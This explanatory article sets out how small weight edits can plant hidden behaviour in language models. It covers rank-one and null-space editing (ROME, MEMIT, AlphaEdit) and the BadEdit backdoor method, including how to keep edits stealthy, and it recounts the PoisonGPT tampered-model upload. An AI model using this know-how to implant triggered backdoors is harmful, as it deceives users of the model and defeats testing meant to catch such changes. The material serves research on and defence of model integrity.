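# How small a weight change can implant hidden behaviour in a language model

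## Weights, hidden behaviour and the size of a change

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and developers save in a file called a checkpoint. Anyone who can edit that file can change the model's behaviour without training data or the computing power that training takes. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as correcting an outdated fact. The same access also lets someone install covert behaviour, which is behaviour deliberately placed in a model that ordinary use and testing do not reveal.

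Researchers have tried to find out how small a weight edit can be and still implant hidden behaviour. Their answers look inconsistent at first because "small" has at least five meanings in this literature, and an edit that is tiny in one sense may change every number in a matrix. Telling these meanings apart requires a basic understanding of how a model is built.

### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

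A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector's length is the model's width. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

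A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at a pronoun can pick up material from an earlier noun. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and holds most of a typical model's weights. Recent open models mostly use a gated MLP, which has three matrices: a gate projection G, an up projection U and a down projection D. For an input vector h from the residual stream it computes

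MLP(h) = D [ SiLU(G h) ⊙ (U h) ]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) acts as a smooth switch. At z = 5 the switch gives about 4.97, and at z = −5 it gives about −0.03.

The formula is easier to follow as a sum over neurons, the view that *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) takes over from earlier work on transformers. Neuron n consists of one row of G, one row of U and one column of D, written gₙ, uₙ and dₙ. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on backdooring AI agents through dormant neurons, gives the neuron's activation and its contribution in the same form:

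aₙ(h) = SiLU(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h)

MLP(h) = a₁(h) d₁ + a₂(h) d₂ + … + a_N(h) d_N

Each neuron therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector, dₙ, to the residual stream, and the multiple depends on how the input aligns with gₙ and uₙ. A neuron whose gate row points away from most inputs adds almost nothing for those inputs but can add a lot for the few that align with it.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, treat gₙ and uₙ as "readers" of the residual stream and dₙ as its "writer". Multiplying dₙ by the model's final matrix gives every token a score, which is high for tokens the neuron makes more likely. A few neurons promote a single coherent concept, but most mix several, so overwriting a neuron usually removes its contributions to more than one concept.

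### Backdoors and write access

A backdoor is a covert behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The resulting output is called the payload. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a harmless example. Khilar trained small open models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase, the trigger, before the question and changed the target answer to agree with whatever the user had suggested. The trained model still corrected its users except after that phrase, when it gave the payload, which was false agreement. The trigger is four tokens long and the main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 entries, so a tester guessing blindly would face about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates of that length.

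Khilar installed the behaviour through training data. Here, somebody already has write access to a finished checkpoint and can change the weights directly. That person may be an insider at the company that trained the model, or somebody who redistributes a copy. Either can make an edit, test the result and try again before anybody else sees the file.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) discuss both routes in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They point out that insiders already have valid credentials and need no elaborate intrusion. For redistribution, they cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers used a near-copy of a trusted name to get users to download a tampered model. They also describe how the security firm Wiz gained access to public and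 private models on Hugging Face through weak separation between customers. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations take models from third parties and cannot see how they were trained.

There is little evidence of real attacks. Reese and colleagues tried the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and, as of January 2026, had identified no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. Most of the insider cases they list are thefts of code or trade secrets. The case closest to tampering is an allegation that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training. The evidence below comes from laboratory experiments, so it shows what an editor could do but little about how often anyone does it.

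### Measuring what an edit does

Almost every experiment measures the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears, and clean accuracy, which is the share of untriggered inputs that the model still answers correctly. Khilar's working backdoors have a success rate near 1.00 and leave clean accuracy at about 0.88, where it was before the backdoor was implanted. Both measures date from attacks on classifiers, which output one label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) explains that for models that write free text, experimenters have to define what counts as the intended behaviour, and some replace clean accuracy with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

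A high success rate is weaker evidence when the test is small. If a backdoor works on 100 prompts out of 100, the true failure rate could still be around 3%. Small tests also weaken claims of stealth, because a few hundred ordinary prompts will usually not reveal a behaviour that appears once in 10,000.

Leakage occurs when the implanted behaviour appears even though the trigger is absent or only approximate. Measuring clean accuracy reveals some of it, but leakage is most likely in text that resembles the trigger, and standard benchmarks contain hardly any such text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) therefore also reports near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally on inputs close to the real trigger. It stayed high for the paper's backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Khilar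 trained some models with both the trigger and a decoy, a phrase that shares part of the trigger's wording but is paired with honest answers. Khilar suspects that without such contrasts, a backdoor that responds to one phrase will often respond to its close variants too.

All these scores depend on somebody choosing the right test. A more general measure compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the edit. If p(t) is the old probability of token t and q(t) the new one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

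KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log [ p(t) / q(t) ]

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then about 0.04. If the two probabilities swap places, it is about 1.76. Experimenters average this over many positions in a text.

Average KL depends heavily on the text used to measure it. If a trigger appears at one position in a million, even a complete reversal there adds less than two millionths to the average. KL on ordinary text therefore measures the edit's other effects and barely reflects the backdoor, which has to be measured separately on text containing the trigger.

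Some evidence suggests that KL tracks damage better than distance in the weights does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image network on a new task and recorded how much it forgot of an old one. KL from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while several measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In their language models, KL accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a still weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and cases in which a larger divergence accompanied less forgetting. KL is therefore useful as a general warning sign, but it does not replace testing particular abilities.

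### Five measures of size

The simplest measure of an edit is the number of weights it changes. This is also the first number someone will see when they compare a suspect file with a reference checkpoint, a trusted earlier copy of the same model.

Rank describes the pattern of the change within one matrix. A rank-one update is the outer product of two vectors, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. An update of rank k is a sum of k rank-one updates. A matrix with 2,048 rows and more than 2,048 columns can have a rank of at most 2,048.

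The relative norm measures the size of a weight change compared with the size of the original weights. For original weights θ₀ and a change Δ, it is ‖Δ‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A relative norm of 1% could mean that every weight changed by about 1%, or that a few changed by much more.

The number of bits flipped matters to an attacker who can only change a model by disturbing the computer's memory while the model is running. Checkpoints commonly store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which some bits set the number's scale and others its finer digits.

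The last measure of size is the count of numbers needed to specify the edit. These are the numbers an editor must compute, or send to somebody else so that they can reproduce the change from the original file.

In an example model of width 2,048, each layer has 8,192 neurons and three MLP matrices. Each matrix has 2,048 × 8,192 = 16,777,216 weights, so the MLP of one layer has about 50.3 million. Here are four possible edits to that layer.

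| Edit | Weights changed | Rank | Relative norm | Bits flipped | Numbers to specify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one bit in D | 1 | 1 | From negligible to enormous | 1 | 1 position |
| Rewrite one gated neuron | 6,144 | 1 in each of three matrices | About 1.6% of the layer's MLP | Up to 98,304 | 6,144 |
| Rank-one update of D | Up to 16,777,216 | 1 | Whatever the editor chooses | At least 1 per changed weight | 10,240 |
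| Multiply D by 1.01 | 16,777,216 | 2,048 | 1% of D | At least 1 per weight | 1 |

Rewriting a gated neuron means replacing gₙ, uₙ and dₙ, which have 2,048 entries each, so 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights change. A rank-one update of the down projection replaces D with D + v rᵀ, where v has 2,048 entries and r has 8,192. Specifying this update takes 10,240 numbers, less than twice as many as the neuron edit, but if neither vector contains a zero, it changes all 16.8 million entries of the matrix. That is more than 2,700 times as many weights as the neuron edit changes, although the two edits are similar in rank.

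Multiplying a matrix by 1.01, as in the last row, takes one number to describe but changes every weight, and the change has full rank. Changing a single bit is the smallest edit by four of the measures, but if that bit sets the scale of its weight, the weight can grow by many orders of magnitude and dominate the norm of the whole matrix.

In bfloat16 a weight has only eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight tends to vanish when the file is saved. If the factor in the table had been 1.001, rounding would have returned every entry to its old value, and the edit would have had size zero by all five measures. Rounding can also make an edit look more complicated than it is. The entries of v rᵀ are not exactly representable, so each picks up its own small error, and the difference between the two saved files is no longer strictly rank one.

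### What ordinary training changes

Whether 6,144 weights or 1% of the norm is a small change depends on how much ordinary training changes a model. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

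These stages differ greatly in how far they move the weights relative to the weights' norm. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured released checkpoints, mostly of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by about 37% of their norm, and supervised fine-tuning by about 15%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model moved them by 0.06% to 0.15%, and DPO stages by a similar amount or less. *PRISM* (2026) reports a comparable gap for mid-training, an earlier phase of further training on selected data, which changed the weights 370 to 580 times as much as the reinforcement learning that followed.

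Rewriting a single neuron can produce a larger relative norm of change than a full round of preference training, though it alters far fewer weights. If an editor replaces a neuron's weights with unrelated values of the same typical size, the change has a relative norm of 1/64 within that layer's MLP, or about 0.35% over a whole model of a billion similar weights. Shiromani puts the entire DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, a model of about that size, at 0.085%.

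Researchers disagree more about how many weights training changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, a term it uses broadly to include DPO and similar methods. Across seven algorithms and ten models, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its original weights after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread fairly evenly across nearly all the matrices, and the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

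Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the selected weights, and reproduced the full effect of training. The resulting models matched those from the original runs on 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights, or on all of them at a looser tolerance, and scored slightly higher on average.

The count of unchanged weights depends on the tolerance, though. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0005 could change by 2% and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a tolerance that scales with each weight, which in effect checks whether the stored bits are identical. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast between the two kinds of training remains but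 is weaker.

The share of weights counted as changed depends on how change is measured. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in variants of Qwen3-14B, under both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, while Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% unchanged in a reinforcement-learning run on a model from the same family. Differences in storage format or tolerance could produce such a gap. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of values in its matrix. By that measure, no weight changed in the two reinforcement-learning runs it covers.

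Researchers also disagree about why so many weights stay unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the training data explains it, because reinforcement learning mostly uses text to which the model already gives high probability, so little has to change. They show that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own accepted answers leaves 91.2% of weights unchanged, compared with only about 7% for DPO on unfamiliar data.

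Others give rounding a larger role. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% look the same after conversion to bfloat16 because the steps are too small for the format. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding plays a role but think it cannot explain everything. In five runs with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would produce, which suggests that the original model influences which weights visibly change. The evidence that rounding is the immediate cause looks strong, since changing the number format alone removes the sparsity.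 The sparsity is still real for anyone comparing saved files, because the files contain the rounded values.

The finding of nearly full rank also needs care, because it depends on how rank is measured. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares several measures on the same updates. If rank counts every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest, a supervised update of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B reaches 97% of full rank, and pure noise reaches 99.6%. Stable rank instead divides the total squared size of an update by the squared size of its strongest direction, and on this measure noise scores 4.5 times as high as the same update. Both figures are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. In the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, only 13% of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce, so the nearly full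 rank there may result as much from the storage format as from the training.

### Why size and effect come apart

None of the five measures includes the direction in which the weights moved, and the effect on behaviour depends mostly on that direction. Altaf demonstrates this with Qwen3-0.6B, whose base model solved 59.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When Altaf added random changes to the base model's matrices, each as large as the change from the developers' own post-training, the score fell to between 4% and 6%, whether or not the random changes also matched the real one's rank structure exactly. The released assistant model, which is the base model plus the real change, scored 64.5%.

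Shiromani measures how much the direction of a weight change matters. For a small step along a direction Δ, the KL divergence between the new and old predictions grows with the square of the step's length, and its coefficient depends on how strongly that direction changes the token scores. Shiromani divides this coefficient by its average for random directions of equal length and calls the result leverage. Pretraining has a leverage of about 1 on ordinary prose, the same as an average random direction. Supervised fine-tuning has a leverage of about 5, reinforcement learning roughly 400 to 1,500, and DPO roughly 400 to 23,000. The DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B has a leverage of 1,452. Because the effect grows with the square of the length, a random change would have to be about 38 times as long, or about 3% of the weights' norm, to shift the predictions equally far.

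Leverage measures how far a weight change moves a model's predictions, whether or not they improve. High leverage is therefore compatible with Altaf's result, in which the random changes did the damage. Altaf's figures fit this reading. The real update raised the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text from 18.1 to 50.1, because an assistant no longer predicts plain text as well as a base model. The random changes raised it only to 33.1. The real update moved the predictions further and still made the model better at mathematics.

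A backdoor needs a weight change that strongly affects the output on triggered text and barely affects it on everything else. The rank-one update shows how this is possible. Let a be the vector of all 8,192 neuron activations in the layer. The original down projection outputs D a, and the edited one outputs D a + (r · a) v. The extra term is zero whenever r · a is zero, however long v is and however many of the 16.8 million entries have changed. Inputs with this property form the null space of the change. An editor would want r to line up with the activations that the trigger produces and to be nearly at right angles to those of ordinary text. Real activations overlap, so the separation is never perfect, and the quality of the edit depends on how well the editor can separate them by choosing the 10,240 numbers in r and v.

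## Rank-one and low-rank edits computed in closed form

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) showed that a rank-one update to a single matrix can replace a false or outdated fact without retraining the model. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), works in closed form, using a formula to choose r and v directly instead of reaching them through many small training steps. Most calculated edits that implant hidden behaviour build on this algebra, and AI systems that write weight edits have also arrived at rank-one updates.

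### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Let W be the down projection, called D above, and let k be the vector of neuron activations it multiplies, so that the layer's output is W k. Meng and colleagues interpret this product as a memory lookup, in which the key k encodes a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the stored value W k encodes information about that subject, such as its location in Seattle.

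Any matrix W can serve as a linear associative memory, which maps keys to values. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the matching values are the columns of V, storing them means choosing W so that WK is as close to V as possible. Researchers described such memories in 1972.

Mor Geva and others had proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, but they treated each neuron as a separate memory. In ROME the key is the pattern across all the neurons, so a fact doesn't have to be tied to a single neuron. Meng and colleagues worked with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), older open models without the gated design described earlier. The same algebra works for gated models because the down projection has the same role in both.

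### Tracing a fact to a layer

ROME edits only one of a model's dozens of layers. Meng and colleagues chose that layer with a method they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they record every internal vector while the model predicts "Seattle". In the second they add random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". In the third they keep the noise but restore one recorded vector, at one layer and one position in the text. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information about the fact.

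The noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contribution at that position, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they froze the feed-forward layers in their noisy state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that those vectors act through the feed-forward layers above them.

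Meng and colleagues inferred from this that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the position where the model gives its answer.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

Before using the formula, the editor needs a key k and a new value v. For the key, Meng and colleagues average the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. For the value, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer, with a KL penalty that keeps the model's general description of the subject close to the original. Only the last step, writing the pair into the matrix, is in closed form.

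The new matrix W′ has to return v for the key k exactly, and it should disturb the existing pairs in K and V as little as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

The edit changes the weights by Δ = W′ − W. If training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs, its errors are uncorrelated with the keys, so the cross term in the squared error vanishes and the edit raises the total error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². With C = KKᵀ, this increase is the sum of δCδᵀ over the rows δ of Δ. Each row must satisfy δk = s, where s is the matching entry of the desired shift v − Wk.

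Minimising a quadratic expression under one linear condition is a standard problem for Lagrange multipliers. The solution makes every row a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the condition fixes the multiple. Putting the rows together gives

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

This is a rank-one update of the form v rᵀ described earlier. The column vector is the shift v − Wk, and the row vector r is C⁻¹k divided by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

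The formula needs only C, which has to be estimated because nobody can list the keys that a model stored during training. Meng and colleagues estimate it from the activations that Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying C by a constant does not change the formula's result, so C can be the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, which is the uncentred covariance of the keys. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly ordinary text activates each neuron, and the off-diagonal entries measure which neurons tend to fire together.

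### A case with two neurons

Take a layer with two neurons and C = diag(4, 1), so that ordinary text drives the first neuron harder than the second. The editor wants to change the output for the key k = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), its product with k is 1.25, and r = (0.2, 0.8). Any other key k′ receives the share r · k′ of the shift:

| Key | Share of the shift |
|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1 |
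| (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| (4, −1) | 0 |

The edit relies mostly on the second neuron because ordinary text uses it less. A key other than the target therefore receives a fifth of the shift if it activates only the first neuron, and four fifths if it activates only the second. The key (4, −1) is orthogonal to r, so it lies in the null space of the change and its output is unchanged.

If the editor ignored C, the row vector would be (0.5, 0.5). This gives the smallest-norm weight change that achieves the shift, and the norm of the ROME edit is about 17% larger. But averaged over ordinary keys, the squared disturbance from the ROME edit is 0.8 times the squared shift, about a third less than the 1.25 times from the smaller edit.

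### What one edit achieves

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, edits succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases not used in the edit. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

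The success criterion is lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than one alternative and need not be what the model writes. Meng and colleagues therefore also looked at generated text. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine, while the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with a constrained form of fine-tuning on 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to find the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, though they judged it somewhat less fluent.

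A rank-one edit changes a moderate number of weights but takes few numbers to specify. The down projection of one GPT-2 XL layer has 1,600 × 6,400 = 10.24 million weights, about 0.7% of the model, and 1,600 + 6,400 = 8,000 numbers specify the whole change. The edit works in only one direction. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is a landmark in some city does not teach it to name the Space Needle when someone asks for that city's landmarks. That requires a second edit.

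Changing one fact is enough to implant covert behaviour. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the edited model under a name that differed by one letter from that of EleutherAI, the group that had released GPT-J. The model answered other questions normally, and the company's benchmark comparison showed almost no difference from the original. A benchmark that does not ask about the Moon landing would be unlikely to reveal the change. PoisonGPT needed no separate trigger because asking about the altered fact produced the false answer. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the wider weakness is an ecosystem where anyone can upload and download altered models without verification.

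### Whether tracing finds the right layer

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. When they tried the edit at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, it worked best at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the strongest effects. The match was approximate, since tracing peaked at layer 15 and the edits generalised best at layer 18.

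*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested ROME and several other editing methods and found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. A successful edit at some layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the original fact there.

A conjecture in the ROME paper helps explain this. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. If that is right, tracing can correctly show where a model recalls a fact, and an editor can still write the replacement elsewhere. An editor does not need to know where a behaviour resides to override it, but tracing is still useful as a rough guide. The default ROME layer for GPT-J, layer 6, comes from tracing results averaged over many facts, and it works well.

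### Many facts over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and applying it thousands of times in a row ruins the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches under the name MEMIT. Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. With thousands of new pairs, exact conditions would leave the solution too little freedom, so MEMIT minimises the sum of both errors:

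‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

The original matrix satisfies WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, again on the assumption that training left it at the least-squares solution. Subtracting this equation removes the old values, which nobody knows, and leaves

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

Here R holds the shifts that the new facts require. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a factor λ, which sets how much weight the old memories carry against the new ones. This is still the standard account of the method. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses MEMIT as its representative of calculated edits and repeats the derivation, including the assumption about training. Transformer training does not guarantee that assumption, so the formula is best seen as an approximation that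 experiments have to justify.

For a single new fact, the MEMIT update points in the same direction as the ROME update but is smaller. In the two-neuron case with C₀ = diag(4, 1), it gives the edited key 1.25 / 2.25, or about 56%, of the intended shift, and it shifts every bystander by the same fraction of what ROME would.

MEMIT makes up for this by spreading the edit over several layers. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues edit layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing showed that the feed-forward parts matter. They first calculate what the residual stream should contain after layer 8. Then they edit the layers in ascending order, with each edit meant to supply an equal share of what is still missing: a sixth at layer 3, a fifth of the remainder at layer 4, and so on. They recompute the activations after each edit because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it.

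After being edited with 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. Applying ROME 10,000 times in sequence gave only 21.0% accuracy on the edited questions and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

Each fact that MEMIT inserts adds at most one to the rank of the change in each matrix. A batch of 20 facts therefore makes a change of rank 20 or less, but a batch of 10,000 exceeds GPT-J's width of 4,096, so the change can reach full rank. MEMIT's edits are low-rank only when the batch is small, as it normally is for a backdoor.

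### Edits confined to the null space

Both formulas trade the new behaviour against the old. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove the trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on ordinary keys. They collect keys for 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, find the directions that these keys do not use, and build a matrix P that projects onto those directions. Every change then has the form ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0, the edited layer gives the same output as before for every collected key:

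(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Within this restricted space, the editor again solves a least-squares problem for the new facts, with a penalty that keeps the change small. If there are several rounds of edits, it adds a term that preserves the facts edited in earlier rounds.

The guarantee is exact in theory but only approximate in practice, because real keys use every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, a measure of how much the keys vary along it, is no more than 0.01. For example, the earlier case could have a third neuron that ordinary text hardly activates, so that C = diag(4, 1, 0.001). For the key (1, 1, 1), the null-space edit then uses only the third neuron, with r = (0, 0, 1), and the bystanders (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) now receive none of the shift. But an ordinary key typically has a third entry of about 0.03, so it receives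 about 3% of the shift.

If the target key had a third entry of only 0.1, the row vector would have to be ten times as long to produce the same shift, and ordinary keys would receive about 32% of that shift. A null-space edit therefore leaves ordinary text nearly unaffected only when the target key has a large component in directions where ordinary keys have very little.

The ROME formula gives nearly the same row vector in this example, about (0.0002, 0.001, 0.999), because C⁻¹ already favours quiet directions. The hard constraint matters more when edits accumulate. Fang and colleagues measured its benefit after 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, where the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6%, so there was little room for improvement. Even with the constraint,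 the score on similar subjects in Llama 3 dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee covers the keys in the sample, and a fact about a closely related subject can have a key that the sample does not represent.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same success rates on the original three models, although the protection had weakened by the time about 5,000 edits were made. They also tested five newer models. The method worked well on Qwen2.5-3B (99.8% success) and two small Llama 3.2 models (91.7% and 97.5%), but its success rate was only 45% on Gemma-2-2B, and it changed almost nothing on Phi-3.

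Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma result to a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies after each feed-forward layer. The step rescales whatever the layer adds, so the calculated shift may not reach the residual stream intact. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because, even before the edit, the model's scores in this test barely favoured Paris over Berlin where Paris was correct. The measurement may have failed rather than the edit.

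### Why a backdoor is harder than a fact

The natural place to compute a fact's key is the last token of the subject's name, and the subject means much the same thing wherever it appears, but a trigger has to work in any text and at any position. By the middle layers, attention has mixed information from the preceding words into the trigger's representation, so the same trigger produces different keys in different contexts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, conclude that no single key can represent a trigger.

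In the two-neuron case, suppose that a trigger gives the key (1, 1) in one context and (1, 0.2) in another. The rank-one edit for (1, 1) has r = (0.2, 0.8), so the second context receives only 0.36 of the shift, which may be too little to change the output. The editor can require the full shift in both contexts, but only r = (1, 0) satisfies both conditions. The bystander (1, 0) then also receives the full shift, and the average squared disturbance rises from 0.8 times the squared shift to 4 times.

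A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves far more room than this to choose the row vector. But each additional context the edit must cover still restricts that choice and makes leakage harder to avoid.

### BadEdit

BadEdit applies the MEMIT formula to several keys at once. Li and colleagues start from 15 ordinary examples of a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They copy each example, insert the trigger, a rare string of letters, at a random position, and change the answer to the one they want. Each altered example supplies one key, taken at the trigger's position, and one value, found by searching for the output vector that makes the chosen answer most likely.

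The edit to each layer is the sum of two updates. One writes the backdoor, and the other writes the correct answers for the 15 unaltered examples to preserve the model's performance on the task. Li and colleagues spread the edit over three neighbouring layers. They divide the examples into small batches and edit the model once per batch, because examples processed together interfere with one another. Success rates were near 100% with five batches and lower with one.

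The edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and a little over six on GPT-J. The attack success rate was 100% for film reviews in both models and at least 99.8% for two other tasks, sorting news articles by topic and completing factual statements. It was about 96% for the fourth task, where the goal was a negative opinion on any subject. Li and colleagues report that the backdoors mostly survived later fine-tuning.

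For comparison, they installed the same film-review backdoor in GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning and measured the effect on CoQA, an unrelated test of answering questions in conversation:

| Method | Examples | Time | Attack success rate | Exact answers on CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | None | 0% | 44.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 15 | 200 seconds | 73.65% | 33.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 67,349 | About 2.2 hours | About 99% | 31.6% |
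| BadEdit | 15 | 120 seconds | 100% | 44.3% |

With the same 15 examples, fine-tuning reached a success rate of 73.65% and lowered the model's CoQA score by about 25%. More data fixed the success rate but did not prevent the drop in CoQA. The calculated edit saves little time when both methods use 15 examples, so its main advantage is that it leaves other abilities intact. The fine-tuning baseline may also be weaker than necessary, since Li and colleagues updated all the weights, which invites overfitting on so few examples.

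Clean accuracy on the film reviews stayed at 57.8% after the edit. The task has only two possible answers, so the unedited model was barely better than guessing and its accuracy had little room to fall. A second test, with a few worked examples in the prompt, is more informative, and there the unedited and edited models both scored 86.1%.

The edit changes about 31 million weights in GPT-2 XL, or 2% of the model, because it alters three whole down projections. But the change to each matrix has a rank of at most 30, out of a possible 1,600, because the edit uses 15 keys for the backdoor and 15 for the ordinary task.

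The choice of layer mattered little. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, success was close to 100% from layer 15 to layer 35 and clearly lower only in the first ten and last five layers. This agrees with the finding that causal tracing does not identify the best layer to edit.

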